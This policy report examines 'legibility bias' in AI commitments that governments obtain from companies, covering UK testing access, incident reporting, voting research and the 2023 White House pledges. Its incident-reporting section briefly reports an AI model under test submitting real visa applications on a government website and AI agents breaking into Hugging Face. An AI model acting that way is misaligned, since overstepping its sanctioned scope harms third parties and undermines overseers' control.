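# Legibility bias in the AI commitments governments obtain from companies

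## What governments ask of AI companies, and what legibility bias means

Since 2023, governments have obtained various promises from the companies that build advanced AI. Some are about money, such as a plan to put data centres in a particular region. Others are about safety, such as an agreement to let government staff test a new model before release, or to tell an authority when one of the company's systems causes harm. Many of these are voluntary commitments, which are public promises to a government that carry no legal penalty if the company breaks them. Legibility bias is the hypothesis that governments obtain too many promises that the public can easily see and too few that it can't, relative to the public value of each.

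British policy in the second half of 2026 contains an example of each. The Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (18 August 2026) announced new money for one of the areas the government has chosen for data centres, a Scottish base for the computer maker Dell, and support for more than 3,400 jobs. A reader learns a sum, a place and a number of jobs. If the project stalls, people in Lanarkshire will notice the empty site, and a local reporter can ask how many people work there.

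The same government wants its AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which it founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, to test frontier models before release. Frontier models are the most capable general AI models of their time. Testing benefits the public because someone outside the company may find a dangerous ability while the company can still fix the model or hold it back. If the testing stops, daily life looks the same, and only people at the institute or the companies know.

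UK AISI's access to new models from the leading laboratories lapsed in September 2026, after the White House asked the companies to withhold them until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute has no legal power to make companies share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). It regained access after 17 days. Outsiders could follow the episode because the news site Politico had reported the request.

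### The kinds of commitment

The Lanarkshire money is a visible deliverable, meaning a result the public can see on the day a government announces it. Permission to test a model is a less visible condition, meaning a duty whose value depends on its details and on what the company does later. Six kinds of commitment recur in dealings between governments and AI companies, and the first three below are mostly visible deliverables.

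**Investment totals** are the amounts companies say they will spend in a country, often with a location and a number of jobs. These figures are forecasts when they are announced. Official statistics arrive much later and measure something broader. Stan (2026), in *UK digital infrastructure just tripled on paper, not on site*, reports that a new way of counting put British investment in digital infrastructure at £11.2 billion in 2025, three times the figure under the old official measure, while actual spending fell by 4% from the previous year. A national total like this cannot show whether a particular company kept its promise.

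**Institutes** are public bodies that governments set up to study or test AI. A government can create one itself, but the institute needs companies' cooperation to test unreleased models. Anyone can see that an institute has opened, but finding out what powers it has, or whether its purpose has changed, takes more reading. Ten members, including Britain, the United States and the European Union, formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. The network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, has since replaced "safety" in its name with "Measurement, Evaluation and Science" and describes its work as refocused on the science of evaluation (NAAIMES, 2026). A newspaper reader might notice the new name, but it would take a specialist to work out whether any member can test more or fewer models as a result.

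**Summit pledges.** Companies sign a text at an international meeting. The signatures are visible, but what the text covers may not be. At the AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023, for instance, companies agreed to voluntary testing before release, which is less visible than the agreement itself.

The other three kinds are evaluation access, incident reporting and audit rights. Any of them fits in a headline, but the headline conveys very little about what the government has obtained. That depends on the timing, how deeply outsiders can look, who reads the result, and what happens if the result is bad.

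**Evaluation access** is permission for a government or another outside body to test a model on stated terms. Testing before the company offers the model to the public is called pre-release testing. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, compared the terms in published evaluation reports and standards, and found that access before release ranged from none to more than 20 business days. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, had less than a week with Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. More time lets testers design their own tests, fix the ones that break and run them again, but it also ties up company staff and can delay a release.

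The depth of access varies as much. With black-box access, testers send the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access covers the whole system and lets testers train the model further to see what it can then do. Deeper access reduces the chance of a false negative, where testers miss a dangerous ability. Testers who get no access before release are in the worst position because they must work with the commercial product. Its guardrails can hide what the model is capable of, and its usage limits may keep them from running enough trials. These testers also depend on what the company tells them about training data, safeguards and its own test results.

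The phrase "access for testing" does not specify how much access testers get. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for "appropriate" access but, as Charnock and colleagues note, does not specify what that means in practice. They propose three levels, from black-box access with minimal information up to white-box access with comprehensive information, and think the code's wording could cover all of them. The deepest level is not always the best choice. Testers who can see a model's internals could leak trade secrets or work out the model's size and design, and companies need staff to prevent that. Charnock and colleagues believe that safeguards from other industries can probably contain these risks, but a government that settles for shallow access may have done so after weighing them.

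In 2024, after suggestions that the institute was not getting unreleased models, members of the British parliament asked the right questions about who reads the test results and what follows from them. Computer Weekly reported that their committee wanted the government to disclose which models the institute had tested before release, what kind of tests it ran, a summary of the findings, and whether the developers changed anything as a result. If a government cannot answer those questions in public, voters have to take the testing on trust. Even a good test may not lead to action. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when a company and a public body reach different conclusions about a model's safety.

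**Incident reporting** is a duty to tell an authority, within a set time, when an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case from that year in which an Anthropic model under test was meant to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it, filing 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and disclosed it publicly in October. The White House then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, before anyone had settled what counts as an incident or which office should receive reports. It put an official in charge of designing a disclosure process some days later.

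Depending on those details, a reporting duty may require very little. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, discusses an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Officials in California said the incident fell below the threshold at which state law requires a report. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but European rules do not require an independent investigation. The brief recommends that reporting duties cover near misses, as well as events during training, testing and internal use, which customers would not see. It also recommends that developers preserve specified data for investigators, and that someone check afterwards that the company made the repairs it planned.

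**An audit right** is the power of an outside party to inspect a company's practices and report the findings to someone other than the company. Unlike a test of a model, an audit can examine whether the company follows its own safety rules, who has access to the model's files, and whether staff who raise concerns get an answer. An audit's value depends heavily on who picks and pays the auditor. Some audits examine a single system for a few weeks, while others are continuous and designed to produce accurate findings even if the company tries to mislead the auditor. Much of the material is legitimately confidential, so the public will usually see a summary at most. It therefore matters a great deal whether a regulator gets the full report and can act on it.

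### Where the word comes from

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott used "legibility" to describe how states make societies easier for central officials to understand. Early states knew very little about who their subjects were, what land they held or how much it yielded. Officials needed to know these things to tax people, conscript them and prevent rebellion, and Scott interprets permanent surnames, standard weights and measures, and land surveys as tools for making society legible.

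In *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), an essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound, Scott illustrates the idea with a small road in Connecticut between Durham and Guilford. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. These names work for residents but not for an ambulance dispatcher, because several nearby towns have a Durham Road too. State maps therefore call it Route 77, so that a stranger can find it without local knowledge.

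In legibility bias the roles are reversed, and the voter is the stranger trying to read the government. A voter who wants to judge a minister's dealings with AI companies has little time and no inside knowledge, so an investment total helps them rather as a route number helps a stranger.

Scott also describes how people respond when they know what an outsider is measuring. France once taxed houses by their doors and windows, because an assessor could count these from the street and estimate the size of the dwelling. Peasants responded by building houses with fewer openings, which harmed rural health for more than a century. The hypothesis about AI commitments assumes a similar response in the opposite direction, with governments supplying more of what voters can count because voters reward it. The parallel is limited because the officials Scott describes could impose surnames and redraw maps,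 whereas voters cannot make a government publish its testing agreements, and the government has a large say in what they see.

"Legibility bias" is not an established term, though there are a few related uses. Wei Dai's forum post *legible vs illegible ai safety problems* separates the dangers that company leaders and policymakers readily understand from those they do not. Legibility bias concerns how voters see these decision-makers, rather than how decision-makers see problems. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) uses "visibility-first governance" to describe a state that has rules for identifying the AI systems it runs before it has binding rules that let affected people challenge those systems' decisions. "Visibility" there means visibility to the state, as legibility does in Scott.

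### Visibility and verifiability

A promise that is easy to see may still be hard to check. Verifiability means how easily someone can find out later whether the company or government kept its word. Ordinary usage doesn't clearly separate legibility from verifiability, and neither does some of the writing that borrows from Scott. The blog post *epistemic legibility* (2022) uses "legible" for claims that are easy to check, and points out that such claims can still be wrong. Its example is an exact figure for English GDP in 1700 that the writer made up. In this report's terms, the figure is verifiable, because it comes with a stated method and source that would let a reader refute it.

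The table gives one AI example for each combination. One example comes from American state law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank AEI, describes how California, New York and Illinois have all legislated on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A safety framework is a company's written account of how it will assess and limit severe risks.

| | Easy to verify later | Hard to verify later |
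|---|---|---|
| **Visible on the day** | A new institute: anyone can check that UK AISI exists, hires staff and publishes work | The 2023 summit pledge on testing before release: in 2024 MPs had to ask which models the institute had tested |
| **Less visible on the day** | A legal duty to publish a safety framework: anyone can look for the document | A duty to report incidents during a company's internal use of a model: often only the company knows that one has happened |

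Investment totals do not fit neatly into any one cell. It is easy to establish whether a data centre stands in Lanarkshire, but harder to establish whether the project "supported" 3,400 jobs, because "supported" can include jobs at suppliers or jobs that would have existed anyway. How easily a promise can be checked also depends on who is checking. UK AISI's staff know exactly how many days they had with a model, but a voter may never find out. An audit right partly remedies this by letting someone outside the company check promises that the public cannot.

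### Three separate claims

People who complain that governments prefer announcements to substance may mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

The mildest claim is that governments *publicise* visible commitments more. This is easy to test by counting press releases, and it is very likely true, if only because £300 million is easier to fit in a headline than the terms of grey-box access. It is also compatible with good policy, since a government could negotiate excellent testing terms and say almost nothing about them while publicising a data centre.

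A stronger claim, and the one that defines legibility bias, is that governments obtain visible commitments out of proportion to their value. Counting commitments cannot test this, because one enforceable right to test models might be worth more than twenty investment announcements, and there is no agreed scale for comparing them. Researchers also learn about commitments largely from what governments choose to publish, so they may miss confidential testing agreements, which would make the bias look larger than it is. Some evidence already points the other way, since the three American states put incident reporting into law even though it is a duty with very little public visibility. The ten gaps that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of any statutory power over model access, fit the claim better. But a gap shows only that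 the government lacks something. The government may have asked for it and been refused, or had too little bargaining power to ask.

The most serious accusation is that governments give up less visible commitments to get visible ones. Supporting it would take evidence of the trade itself, such as a draft containing a testing clause that was dropped before signing, or testimony from someone who was at the negotiations. A visible gain alongside a missing safeguard is weak evidence, because the company may have offered the investment for its own commercial reasons, regardless of what the government asked about testing.

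Britain's refusal to legislate shows how easily a critic can assume this last claim without proof. Business Quarter, in *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), reported in December that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, had rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. Reynolds argued that if Britain acted alone it could lose access to technology from overseas, since frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China. Britain is openly giving up a less visible condition, but it hopes to keep the use of foreign models, not to gain an investment total or a signature at a summit. Reynolds's stated reason was a weak bargaining position, so a critic who suspects the government wanted good headlines would need other evidence.

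## Why politicians might prefer visible results, and the rival explanations

Politicians who want to win elections have a reason to favour results that voters will notice. That alone doesn't explain why a government would obtain too few of the commitments that voters don't notice, since it could in principle obtain both. The fuller argument comes from work in political science and economics that predates any negotiation with an AI company.

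### Credit, measurement and visibility

In *Congress* (1974), David Mayhew asks how members of the US Congress would behave if they cared above all about re-election. On his account, they spend much of their time on credit claiming, which means trying to make voters believe that a member personally caused the government to do something the voters like. Voters who believe this will want to keep the member in office to do it again.

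Politicians benefit from claiming credit only if voters believe them. Congress has 535 members, so hardly anyone will believe a single member who says they curbed inflation. Members therefore look for benefits small enough to trace to one member, such as a grant or a dam. "Shiny construction projects seem especially useful," Mayhew writes. Voters can't easily check who was responsible for a dam, so a member may get credit without having done anything.

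A data centre suits this kind of politics well because a minister can stand next to the chief executive when the company announces it. People protected by a duty to report incidents may never find out that it protected them. *Credit Claiming and Accountability* (2025), a working paper from the Center for Effective Lawmaking, makes the point that legislators must publicise their work to benefit from it. The same is true of ministers, which puts terms that take ten minutes to explain at a disadvantage.

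Mayhew's account leaves room for less visible work. Members of specialised committees can claim credit with small audiences that follow the details and have something to offer in return. In the 1960s the postal unions watched the post office committees closely, and gave money and volunteers to members who voted their way on pay. AI safety groups and technology reporters could be such an audience for rules on testing. Mayhew also describes position taking, where a politician benefits from making a public statement that voters like, whether or not anything follows. A minister can benefit from a summit pledge in this way even if the companies change nothing afterwards.

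Credit claiming explains why politicians pursue visible results, but not why other results should suffer. The usual source for the second point is *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), which studies a worker with several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. Its example is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expect this to make teachers work harder, while critics expect teachers to drop whatever the test doesn't cover, such as curiosity or good writing, because their time is limited and only the tested skills raise their pay. Factory workers on piece rates may likewise produce more at lower quality, or neglect the machines. The paper shows that a flat wage can be the best contract even when the employer can measure one of the tasks well, because rewarding that task draws attention away from the others.

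If we treat voters as the employer and a minister as the worker, the investment total corresponds to a test score. The minister has limited time and goodwill with a company's executives, and uses both to get results that voters can measure.

Mani and Mukand (2007), in *Democracy, visibility and public good provision*, turned this idea into a model of elections. They wanted to explain why some democracies prevent famine but tolerate chronic malnutrition, which kills far more people. In their model a government provides two public goods. The outcome for each good is

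z = τ + e + ε

where τ is the government's competence, e is the effort and money it puts into that good, and ε is everything else that affects the outcome, including luck. Voters see z for both goods but can't see τ or e. They want to re-elect a competent government, so they try to work out τ from the outcomes.

A good is less visible, in Mani and Mukand's sense, if its outcome reveals less about competence. The outcome may be hard to observe, or it may be easy to observe but depend on many other things. Literacy is an example of the latter, since it also depends on parents and teachers. Sensible voters give each outcome a weight equal to its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of ε. The government knows this and shifts resources until

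(marginal cost of good A) ÷ (marginal cost of good B) = (precision of A) ÷ (precision of B).

If outside causes make the outcome of B four times as variable as that of A, the government will keep adding to A until its last unit costs four times as much as B's. How much the public benefits from either good does not affect this choice. A planner who cared about welfare would decide based on those benefits and ignore visibility. If voters got nothing from A, the planner would spend nothing on it, but the elected government would still spend more on A than on B.

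Voters in the model expect the government to favour visible goods and discount the results accordingly, so on average the government gains no reputation from favouring them. But a government that stopped would look less competent than it is, because voters would still apply the discount.

AI safety has low visibility by both of Mani and Mukand's criteria. Outsiders rarely see tests of unreleased models, and a year without a serious accident is weak evidence of a government's skill, since the companies' own precautions or luck could explain it.

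The remedies for employment contracts apply only partly to politics. A flat wage has no political equivalent because, as Mani and Mukand point out, elections are winner-take-all. Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is to give the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another. A government could do this by leaving model testing to officials who have no investment target, although ministers would still set those officials' budget.

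Two features of the model are reasons for caution in applying it to Britain or the United States. First, the two goods in the model compete for the same resources. If a company's investment team and safety team deal with different ministries, a minister may be able to announce a data centre without giving up anything on testing. Second, more democracy at first widens the gap between visible and less visible goods, but in an extended version of the model the gap narrows again in highly democratic countries. Mani and Mukand think this is why such countries don't neglect health and education.

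### A worked example

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a minister can obtain one concession from an AI company. An investment announcement is worth 2 units to the public, and voters will notice it with probability 0.9. A duty to report incidents is worth 6 units, and voters will notice it with probability 0.1. If the minister gets credit only for benefits that voters notice, the expected political return is the concession's value multiplied by the probability that voters notice it.

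| | Value to the public | Chance that voters notice | Political return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment announcement | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Incident reporting | 6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The minister takes the investment, and the public ends up 4 units worse off than it could have been. If an AI system then causes an accident and newspapers ask why nobody had to report earlier failures, voters are more likely to notice the value of reporting, even though that value may not have changed. The minister's choice flips once the probability that voters notice rises above 0.3, because 6 × 0.3 = 1.8. A scare can have the same effect without an accident, and the 2026 scare over AI and hacking may be an example.

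The result depends heavily on the assumption that the minister cares only about credit. With these numbers, incident reporting becomes the better choice once the minister gives public value a weight of about 23% and credit the rest. The bias would then arise only if the minister cared little about public value or the gap in visibility were much larger.

### What voters reward

The best-known evidence on whether voters behave as these models assume comes from American disaster policy. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares county results in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending in each county over the preceding three years. It separates relief, which the government pays after a flood or storm, from preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency planning. The analysis tracks changes within each county and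 allows for national swings, so permanent differences between counties can't produce the result.

Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 a person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points in vote share for the president's party. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of preparedness spending prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle, and about $15 in total. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

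Healy and Malhotra's finding looks a lot like the worked example, but one of their further tests weakens the comparison with AI. They divided relief into payments to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops, and collective help, such as clearing debris. Voters rewarded only the payments to individuals. People can see a clean street, so visibility can't be the whole explanation. Voters don't receive payments from an AI investment announcement either, so on this evidence it might not win a president any votes. Healy and Malhotra also had no measure of news coverage, so they couldn't test whether voters had never heard about the preparedness work.

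Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, think that is what happened. In 2021 they surveyed 2,932 American adults and found that 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, while 20% wanted the reverse. They also asked people to judge hypothetical governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on one or the other. The electoral benefit of spending more on prevention was 3.3 times that of spending more on relief. American voters also supported preparedness in real referendums. Between 1990 and 2022, they approved 82% of the 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness that legislatures had put on general election ballots, compared with about 75% of all such referendums.

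In the terms of the worked example, voters seem to understand that prevention is worth 6, so the problem is the 0.1. That makes the bias easier to correct, since publicity might be enough. Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief. But the survey told people exactly what each governor had done. Voters in elections don't get such exact information, and most people can picture a flood wall more easily than a test of an unreleased AI model.

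Evidence on investment is closer to the AI case. Jensen, Malesky and colleagues, in *Pass the Bucks* (2014), asked 1,974 Americans to imagine that their state had competed for a factory with 1,000 jobs. They randomly varied whether the state won and whether it had offered bigger tax breaks than its rivals. Winning made people about 20% more likely to say they would vote for the governor. In a simple comparison, bigger tax breaks added almost nothing when the state won, but moved 3.5% of voters towards the governor when it lost. In their fuller statistical analysis, the gain for a losing state was about 5.2% among all voters and 10.7% among independents.

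So a governor can get credit for a visible attempt that fails. A minister who publicly offers land and electricity for a data centre has some protection if the company goes elsewhere, but one who privately asks for testing access and is refused has nothing to show for it. Politicians may also claim credit for projects that would have come anyway, as Jensen and Malesky (2010) note in *FDI incentives pay—politically*, a short account of the same experiment. Their later book, *Incentives to pander* (Jensen and Malesky, 2018), draws on surveys of voters in the United States, Britain and Canada, and concludes that investment incentives are economically inefficient but politically effective.

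Votes are stronger evidence than answers to a hypothetical question. *The Political Economy of Subsidy-Giving* (Slattery, 2022) uses election results and a hand-collected set of large American subsidy deals from 2002 to 2017. It compares counties that won a subsidised plant with counties in the same state that had been runners-up for a similar one. The governor's vote share rose by 2 to 3 percentage points in the winning counties. The size of the gain was unrelated to the number of jobs promised, and deals with very little news coverage produced no gain. Deals announced in an election year raised the governor's share by about 3.6 points, twice as much as deals from the start of a term, even though the company would not have hired anyone by polling day.

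Governors facing re-election were also no more likely to increase spending on other job programmes with better returns. This is the closest these studies come to showing that visibility distorts the choice between policies, although the alternatives were other ways of creating jobs, not safety rules. Local news reports emphasised a deal's benefits more than its cost, and voters were twice as likely to know how many jobs a company had promised as how much the state had paid. AI investment announcements could mislead similarly if they give the company's spending but leave out what the government offered in return.

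This evidence carries over only in part. Slattery found that people outside the winning county knew very little about the deal, so a national investment total may win few votes even if a particular site wins some. In a survey experiment, Stefano Jud found that American politicians lose support when they give incentives to foreign investments that voters consider low in quality, in that they do little for local living standards. Voters might see a data centre that uses a lot of electricity and employs few people this way. Perhaps most importantly, none of these studies offered voters a choice between investment and oversight of the company making it.

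### Five other explanations

If every minister ignored the newspapers, governments might still collect many investment totals and few audit rights.

Companies may agree to the commitments that burden them least. A company that has already decided to build a data centre can let a minister announce it, and may welcome the publicity. Pre-release testing can delay a product, and an audit can uncover embarrassing problems. A government that has no legal power over a company and doesn't want to drive it abroad will get the easier commitments however hard it pushes for the others. Jonathan Reynolds's case against a British testing law rests on the government being in a similar bargaining position.

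George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that states often promise little more in treaties than they would have done anyway. They were responding to scholars who had concluded that enforcement matters less than people think, because states mostly keep their treaties. They measured the depth of an agreement by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements create a stronger temptation to cheat and so need stronger enforcement. A company's perfect record on a voluntary commitment may therefore mean only that the commitment was shallow.

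A shortage of skilled staff is a more mundane explanation. Deep access to a frontier model is useful only to people who can design tests, run them on expensive hardware and interpret the results within a few days. Such people are scarce, and the companies pay them far more than a civil service can. A government that demands white-box access before it has hired them gains very little and uses up goodwill. Incident reports also need people to read them, and unread reports may be worse than none, because they create a record that the government was told about the incidents. On this view, a minister is right to open an institute first and ask for access later.

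Secrecy may explain some of the apparent gap. If testers find that a model can help someone build a weapon, publishing the details could help that person. Companies also have trade secrets to protect, and may give more to a government that keeps quiet. Good terms would then be hard to see because the government had to agree to secrecy to get them.

Governments may also value growth more than oversight, and voters may agree with them. Mani and Mukand acknowledge that a majority may happen to prefer the more visible good, or that only that good may have a lobby. A finance minister facing weak growth and tight budgets can reasonably rank a large, fairly certain benefit above protection against harms that experts still disagree about. Someone who thinks this ranking is wrong disagrees with the government about values or forecasts, and that disagreement has nothing to do with visibility.

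Finally, officials may doubt that the less visible conditions work. If a government tests a model and misses a dangerous ability, the model may seem safer than it is. A reporting duty achieves little without a workable definition of an incident, and an auditor the company pays may find what the company wants. An official with these doubts could decline such conditions in good faith and wait for better methods. If the doubts are correct, the 6 in the worked example is wrong, and the minister's choice might be right.

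### Telling the explanations apart

The biggest difficulty is that visible promises often also place little burden on companies. An announcement is easy to see because it is simple, and its simplicity is partly why the burden is small. The detailed terms that make a testing agreement hard to follow can each add to the company's burden.

A change to the worked example shows that this can hide the motive completely. Suppose the minister cares only about the public good and has time to press one request. The company will agree to the investment announcement with probability 0.9 and to incident reporting with probability 0.1. The expected public value is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 for the investment and 6 × 0.1 = 0.6 for reporting. These are the same numbers as before, so this minister makes the same choice despite having no interest in credit, and anyone who sees only the result can't tell the two ministers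 apart.

Visible promises are usually easier for companies to keep than obscure ones, so exceptions are more useful for telling legibility bias apart from company resistance. Some obscure promises require almost nothing of a company, such as naming a contact for safety reports or sharing test results it already has. If governments regularly fail to obtain these, company resistance is a poor explanation. Other promises are both visible and burdensome, such as a public commitment to delay a model until it passes a government test. If governments push hard for these and neglect the easy, obscure ones, legibility bias becomes more plausible.

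| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility bias | Governments seldom ask for less visible conditions, or drop them early; they ask more when press coverage rises | Governments press hard for such conditions when nobody is watching |
| Low cost to companies | Governments ask and companies refuse; terms improve when governments gain legal powers or something to withhold | Governments fail to collect safeguards that companies would give freely |
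| Lack of staff | Access goes unused; terms deepen as institutes hire | A well-staffed institute stops asking for access |
| Secrecy | Leaks, court cases or parliamentary inquiries later reveal detailed terms | Later disclosures reveal that the terms were empty |
| Growth before oversight | Governments also do the dull work of growth, such as grid connections, and reject oversight even when it is popular | Governments announce investments and then neglect their delivery |
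| Doubt about effectiveness | Officials give consistent technical reasons and adopt conditions as methods improve | Officials praise the conditions in public but make no effort to get them |

Several of these explanations can be true of the same deal. An accident is hard to use as a test of legibility bias because it affects most of them at once. It makes voters pay attention, but it may also make companies more willing to concede, persuade doubtful officials and free up money for staff. Later events may help to separate the explanations, because press attention usually fades within months, while a new law or a larger testing team lasts longer. If a government lets its new conditions lapse as the headlines disappear, while its powers and staff stay the same, political credit is the likelier motive.

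### Five questions for each case

The same five questions apply to every deal between a government and an AI company, whether it concerns a data centre or an audit.

1. **What did the government announce?** The answer should come from the press release or speech of the day, because officials may describe a deal differently once they know how it turned out.

2. **What did the text specify?** For testing, this means the terms on timing, depth and use of the results. For investment, it means the period, the location and how much of the money is new. Where the text is confidential, its contents are unknown, which is different from their being weak.

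3. **Who can check?** A promise that only the company can check is weaker than one that a regulator can check, even if neither is open to the public.

4. **What did the company deliver?** Following Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, the comparison should be with what the company would probably have done anyway. A company that already tested its models before it promised to test them has kept its word without changing its conduct.

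5. **Which explanation fits?** Evidence of what a government asked for, and what the company refused, is worth more here than the final list of promises. Often no such evidence is public, and then more than one explanation has to stay open.

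## The 2023 White House voluntary commitments

On 21 July 2023, President Joe Biden announced that seven AI companies had made eight promises to his administration about safety, security and public trust. These were the first major commitments leading AI companies had made to a government. The case is useful for studying legibility bias because the White House published the full text and researchers later scored every signatory against it.

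### Three rounds of signatures

In May 2023, Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to discuss the companies' responsibility for managing AI's risks. The White House held a further meeting on cybersecurity at the companies' request. By July, Amazon, Meta and the start-up Inflection had joined the group. Executives from all seven companies came to the White House for the announcement, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Biden Vows to Stay 'Vigilant' on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023).

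In a six-minute speech, Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete" and said that managing the risks of AI would take new laws, regulations and oversight (White House, *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). The Washington Times (2023) reported that the administration wanted to be seen acting on AI while officials and Congress were still considering rules. That would fit a theory of credit claiming, but it is a reporter's interpretation, not testimony from someone who took part in the talks.

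Eight more companies signed on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Several didn't mainly build large models. Nvidia designs chips, for instance, and Adobe sells design software. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as a bridge to government action and listed 20 other countries that officials had consulted. Apple signed in July 2024, which brought the total to 16.

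### What the companies promised

The July 2023 text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, contains these eight commitments:

1. Companies will carry out red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. They will use both their own staff and outside experts, and will pay significant attention to weapons, hacking, the control of physical systems, self-replication and social harms such as bias.
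2. They will "work toward" sharing information about dangers with each other and with governments, and will set up or join a forum for safety standards.
3. They will protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model. Only staff who need the weights will have access, and each company will have a programme to detect insider threats.
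4. They will offer rewards to outsiders who report flaws in their AI systems, or include those systems in their existing bug bounties, which are schemes that pay people for finding security holes.
5. They will develop watermarks or similar ways for people to tell that AI made a sound recording or an image.
6. They will publish reports on what new models can and can't do, including the safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing.
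7. They will prioritise research on social risks, "empower" their trust and safety teams, advance privacy and protect children.
8. They will support the use of AI against problems such as cancer and climate change, support education and training, and help citizens understand the technology.

Most of the first four commitments are less visible ones. Few voters in 2023 were asking for insider-threat programmes or tests of whether a model could copy itself, but the White House obtained promises on both. Journalists also covered this side of the deal. ABC7 New York's *Biden White House, tech companies launch new safeguards around emerging AI technology* summed up the pledges as outside testing, sharing risk data with governments and others, and digital watermarks.

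The public versions left out details and sometimes added promises that were not in the text. Biden told his audience that the companies had agreed to invest in "education and new jobs", but the text covers education and training and has no promise about jobs.

### Which models the promises covered

In July 2023, the commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The scope clause listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the models a new one would have to surpass, so all models already on the market were exempt from these commitments.

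The word "current" makes the clause ambiguous. If it refers to July 2023, the clause covers every later model that is better than GPT-4. If the frontier moves each time a company releases something better, the clause covers only models that are better than every model already released. On that second reading, a company that was always in second place could release models for years without having to red-team them.

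For the September signatories, the White House changed the comparison, so the clause in its *Voluntary AI Commitments* covers models more powerful than the company's own most advanced model. The change made sense for companies like Adobe and Salesforce, which were unlikely to overtake GPT-4 and would have had very few duties under the July wording. Neither version covers a smaller or cheaper model that a company releases alongside its best one.

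The September text was also looser in places. Red-teaming now had to be consistent with privacy law and contracts, and companies had to consider the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". The text also included a new sentence on the different responsibilities of companies with different roles in AI development.

None of this appeared in the September announcement, which said companies would test "their AI systems before their release". A reader would have assumed this meant all their systems. The omission is good evidence for the mildest of the three claims about legibility, that governments publicise the simple version of a deal. It doesn't show that the White House gave anything up to get a better headline.

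The most important omission was monitoring. Neither text assigned an official to check on the companies, set a date for them to report, or attached a consequence to breaking a promise. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. In December 2024, the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, emailed Amazon's press office to ask what progress the company had made on the commitments, and later published the emails (Brennan Center 2025).

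### How the companies scored

The most thorough check is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025). It divides the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the wording of the commitments, such as whether a company has an insider threat detection programme. It scores all 16 companies on each indicator, using a company's flagship model where the indicator concerns a particular model.

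A company got a point only if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator required. Leaks, news reports and outside analysis didn't count. The team collected each company's main documents and used the AI search engine Perplexity to look for more. Two of the four researchers then independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team discussed the other 117.

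That agreement rate is less impressive than it looks, because the team eventually awarded about half of all the points, and two people scoring at random at that rate would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on vague wording in the commitments. For instance, it is unclear what a company must do to "advance" privacy.

The average score was 53.3% in the results section of the published paper, although its abstract has 54% and an earlier version of the abstract has 52%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

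The six highest-scoring companies were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in the same month as the first signing. Its members averaged 74.4% and the other ten companies 40.7%. Companies from the first round also did better than those from the second, at 69.0% against 44.6%. Both rounds had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first-round companies' business better. If so, some high scorers may have changed very little. The study can't settle this because it has no scores from before July 2023.

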